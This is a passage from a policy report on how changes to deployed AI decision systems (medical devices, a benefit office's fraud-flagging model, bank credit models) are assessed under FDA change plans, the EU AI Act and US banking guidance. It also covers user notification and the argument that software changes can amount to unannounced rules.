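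Dabek and colleagues consider this a possible missed opportunity and suspect unidentified barriers. Manufacturers that rarely make large changes may also have little use for a plan. Neither count shows whether devices with plans improved faster or caused less harm, which would be better evidence for the approach.

One manufacturer has used a plan to update Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* explains that the new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity when tested on patients whose data the developers had not used in training. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was not unacceptably worse than the old one for any subgroup they assessed.

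### The EU test

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or modifies the purpose for which it was assessed. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

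For a benefit system, this approval is less strict than the FDA's. Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for public benefits, assess their own compliance without an outside body. After a substantial modification, the provider must therefore assess the system again but doesn't have to wait for a regulator to approve it. The disadvantage is that no independent person has to review the new version before release.

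Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any high-risk system, so whether yearly retraining counts as "continuing to learn" matters less here than for the Act's rules on feedback loops. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the plan needs. A provider could write "we will retrain the model to maintain accuracy" and argue that this covers almost anything. A list of changes with pass marks, as in the FDA's plans, would be much harder to interpret so broadly.

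The European Commission's AI Office is supposed to clarify these points. In June 2026 it was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), and none appear to have been published by early December. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Commission consulted on draft guidelines in May and June, but these cover which systems count as high-risk.

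CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include companies and regulators, suggests borrowing the test for a substantial change from the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules. Under that guide, a change is substantial if it alters a product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. After a substantial change, the provider need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect.

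### A new threshold, a retrained model and a new purpose

CERRE describes a personnel department that lowers the cut-off for shortlisting job applicants, using settings supplied by the vendor. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change, and CERRE leaves open whether the modification is substantial. For the benefit office, whether a change is substantial should depend on the limits in the original assessment. Lowering the threshold to flag 8,000 claims a year would exceed the 5% limit on wrong flags. If the original assessment relied on that limit, the new threshold creates a different level of risk and should count as a substantial modification. A smaller change that stays within the limit could reasonably be routine, especially if the instructions for use list a permitted range of thresholds.

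Whether a change is substantial also determines who is responsible for the system. Under Article 25, an organisation that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider. An office that bought its system could therefore take on the provider's duties by changing one setting. The original provider would have to give the office information and technical help, but CERRE finds that the office has no direct duty to tell the original provider about the change. The purchase contract should require the office to do so and list the settings it may alter.

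The office has to test a retrained model before deciding whether the retraining counts as maintenance or needs new approval, even if the new data is of the same kind as the old. Suppose the retrained model still wrongly flags 3.9% of correct claims overall, but the rate for one group rises from 4% to 7%. CERRE proposes asking whether a change significantly affects performance, bias or robustness, and this one probably does. The change might still need new approval if the office had planned the retraining in advance, because the results also have to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

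A new purpose is easiest to recognise when it falls under a different use on the Act's list. In CERRE's example, a company buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs and then also uses it to decide which employees to promote. If the company instead used it to rank applicants for all its jobs, it would be less clear whether the purpose was new.

If the benefit office started using its scores to suspend payments, that should count as a substantial modification. The scores would still be used for decisions about benefits, but Article 3(23) refers to the purpose the provider assessed, which was selecting claims for an interview. A provider that had defined the purpose as "supporting benefit administration" could argue otherwise, but it should then have assessed the risks of suspending payments from the start.

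Changing one system can cause problems in another. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first provider recalibrates its model under an approved plan, and its accuracy improves. But the second system now receives scores that mean something different from the ones it was tested on, so its alarms may get worse even though it hasn't changed. Neither provider has clearly made a substantial modification. The hospital is best placed to catch this, by listing which systems use each other's outputs and testing them together after every update.

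CERRE warns that a broad definition would discourage providers from improving their systems. Companies that would benefit from a narrow definition, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared. The argument is still sound, because even a repair that halves the error rate "affects" compliance if the word is taken literally. It would be better to treat a repair as routine if it adds no new function or purpose and does not worsen results for any group by more than an agreed amount.

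However, a narrow definition of "substantial modification" could let a provider gradually replace a system through small updates without new approval. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether such updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it worries about the extra work. An office that already compares the current system with the originally assessed version on recent claims would have most of the evidence for this check.

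### Whether Article 111 discourages repairs

Article 111 exempts systems already in use unless their design changes significantly. A recital to the Act equates such a change with a substantial modification. Critics could fairly object that this rewards providers for leaving faults unrepaired. If a repair costs £10,000 but would also end the exemption and trigger £200,000 of compliance work, the provider would have good reason to leave the model as it is and tell customers to work around the fault.

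The incentive is fairly weak for the benefit office. Changes made before the duties begin in December 2027 do not end the exemption, so the office has a reason to make repairs now. Its system must comply by August 2030 anyway, so a major repair in 2028 would only require the office to do that work two years earlier. The office also has duties under data protection and discrimination law, whatever the age of its system.

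The objection is much stronger for private lenders, because their older systems have no such final deadline. A lender could keep its exemption indefinitely by avoiding significant changes. It would also struggle to know which changes are significant. The definition depends on whether the provider foresaw a change in the initial conformity assessment, but a system released before the duties began may never have had such an assessment. CERRE points out a similar gap for general-purpose AI systems, which have no assessed purpose to compare a change against.

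Nobody can yet measure how providers respond, because the duties have not started. The Commission could solve much of the problem by stating in its guidelines that a repair does not end the exemption if it reduces errors without adding risks. Before December 2027, providers of older systems should record each system's purpose, error rates and planned changes so that they can compare later versions with that record.

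### Leaving the decision to the bank

US bank regulators rely on banks to control changes to their own models. For fifteen years, the main reference was SR 11-7, a 2011 document in which regulators told banks to validate material changes. Regulators have since withdrawn it, along with 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three federal bank regulators, announced new joint guidance on 17 April 2026.

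The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and recommends that they match their controls to their size and risks. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) reports that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and quotes one of the regulators as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance therefore cannot require a bank to get approval for a new version of a lending model, or even to report one.

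This avoids delay, but it gives applicants little protection if a bank tests its changes badly. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, although it covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026). It would therefore apply to a bank that retrained its credit model but not to one that replaced the model with a language-model agent, which is a far bigger change. Laws against discrimination in lending still apply in both cases, so a careful bank would keep validating every material change, as banks were expected to do under SR 11-7.

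### Update opacity

A lawful, well-tested update can still mislead the people who use the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses cases where expert users cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from the previous one for the same input. Experienced users have learned when to trust the old version, and some of what they learned may now be wrong.

The pay-cycle repair shows how an improvement can do this. Before the repair, the model flagged about 650 four-weekly earners a year, and only 7% of those flags were right. Experienced officers learned to discount them. Suppose the repaired model still catches the same 48 overpayments in this group but wrongly flags only 3.4% of the group's correct claims, the same rate as for everyone else. It would then flag about 184 four-weekly earners a year, and 26% of those flags would be right. Officers who kept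 dismissing them would miss overpayments that the model had correctly flagged.

Users may lack the information they need because nobody recorded it, it is in a document they never see, or it is too technical for them. The AI Act only partly solves this, because many changes it permits without a new assessment also affect how far users should trust the system. Users would stop reading notices if every change were announced, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose notifying them only of changes above a set level of importance, which can differ between roles.

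The benefit office could notify its officers whenever the share of correct flags changes by more than five percentage points for any group it monitors, or when more than 1% of its stored test cases cross the threshold. These limits are only a starting point. A useful notice for the pay-cycle repair might read:

> From 3 May, the system no longer treats two four-weekly wages in one month as extra income. We expect about 70% fewer flags on people paid every four weeks. About one in four of the remaining flags should be right, up from one in fourteen, so they need the same investigation as any other flag. The system now averages income over a longer period, so actual pay dates need checking for anyone who recently started or left a job.

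The notice should appear beside the first affected scores, because officers may not look for it elsewhere. Dabek and colleagues found that, of the FDA device plans that described how to notify users, 70% used labelling or instructions and only 33% used the device's own interface. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a doctor giving urgent care may have no time to read update documents.

A general notice will not explain every changed score. If a claim scored 0.66 in April and 0.74 in May with the same inputs, the officer should be able to see both scores and the main reason they differ. If the developers cannot find a reason, the office should say so, and the officer should decide the case from the documents.

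### When a software change makes policy

A public body may also need permission from someone other than a product regulator. US agencies must usually publish a draft of a binding rule and invite comments before adopting it. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that agencies can avoid this procedure by changing their software.

The clearest example is the Risk Classification Assessment, a tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses when deciding whether to detain people. ICE removed "release" from the tool's possible recommendations. It did this through a software setting instead of a formal rule, but Talbert cites an estimate that the change cut releases by half.

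Talbert would treat a software change as a possible rule if three conditions hold. First, officials use the system to make decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests. Second, the design limits the lawful lines of reasoning open to them across all cases. Third, the design shapes the official record that a court would later review. This last condition matters because judges cannot ask about an option missing from the record.

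ICE could reply that the tool only makes recommendations, and US law exempts rules about an agency's internal procedure. The estimate partly supports this reply, since releases fell by half but did not stop, so officials could evidently still release people. But US courts also consider whether a policy binds officials in practice. After the change, no fact about a person could lead the tool to recommend release, and the effect on outcomes was very large. That makes a good case for public consultation, although Talbert cites no court ruling that treats this kind of software change as a rule.

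Talbert's other example is weaker. The Social Security Administration requires examiners of disability claims to use eCAT, a program that generates the official explanation of each decision. An update stopped examiners from "inadvertently" basing a decision on a particular rule. If using that rule would have been a mistake, the update enforced existing policy instead of making a new one. The example does show how software can control what a court later sees.

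The test may also miss some changes that affect many people. If the benefit office removed the button that lets officers close a flag, it would take away a lawful option, much as ICE did, and lead to 100 more investigations a year at current rates. Lowering the threshold to flag 8,000 claims would lead to 3,000 more investigations, but officers could still reason about each claim as before. Talbert exempts threshold adjustments only if they do not materially affect outcomes, but it is unclear whether a large adjustment would meet the condition about limiting lines of reasoning. An agency should consult the public about either kind of change if it significantly alters how many people face an investigation, lose a payment or lose their liberty.

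Agencies can consult without publishing the source code. Talbert asks agencies to disclose which options the software offers, in what order officials must consider them, and which parts of the design shape the official record.

### Choosing a route for each change

The benefit office can sensibly reserve its slowest approval route for changes that alter the system's purpose or how many people it affects.

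| Change | Route |
| --- | --- |
| Taking a group out of screening because of a fault | Act the same day and review afterwards |
| Repairing a fault without making results worse for any group | Test, release, notify staff and keep the evidence for inspection |
| Yearly retraining | Follow a plan set in advance, with limits for each group |
| Moving the threshold beyond the assessed range | New assessment, and approval by an official who answers for the treatment of claimants |
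| Using the scores for a new purpose, or removing an option from officers | New assessment where the Act requires it, legal advice and public consultation |

The main weakness of this procedure is that the people who want a change may also decide which row it belongs in. Someone outside the project should make that decision after seeing the test results.

### Records and tests

A reviewer should take three past changes, remove the office's conclusions from the files, and ask an independent person to classify each as planned, routine or substantial. If the answers differ from the office's, its criteria are too vague or it has not followed them. The files should also contain:

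- the assessed purpose, the permitted thresholds and the error limits, all dated before the changes they were used to judge;
- the classification of every change, with the reasons, the test results and the name of the person who decided;
- a comparison of the current version with the one that the provider originally assessed;
- every notice to staff, and to the owners of other systems that use the scores;
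- for public bodies, a list of the options that each update added or removed, with the number of decisions of each type before and after.

The reviewer can then ask two officers what the latest update changed and whether they now treat any flags differently. At a US bank, the reviewer should also check whether the policy on model changes still relies on SR 11-7. If it does, the bank needs to decide which of SR 11-7's rules to keep as its own.
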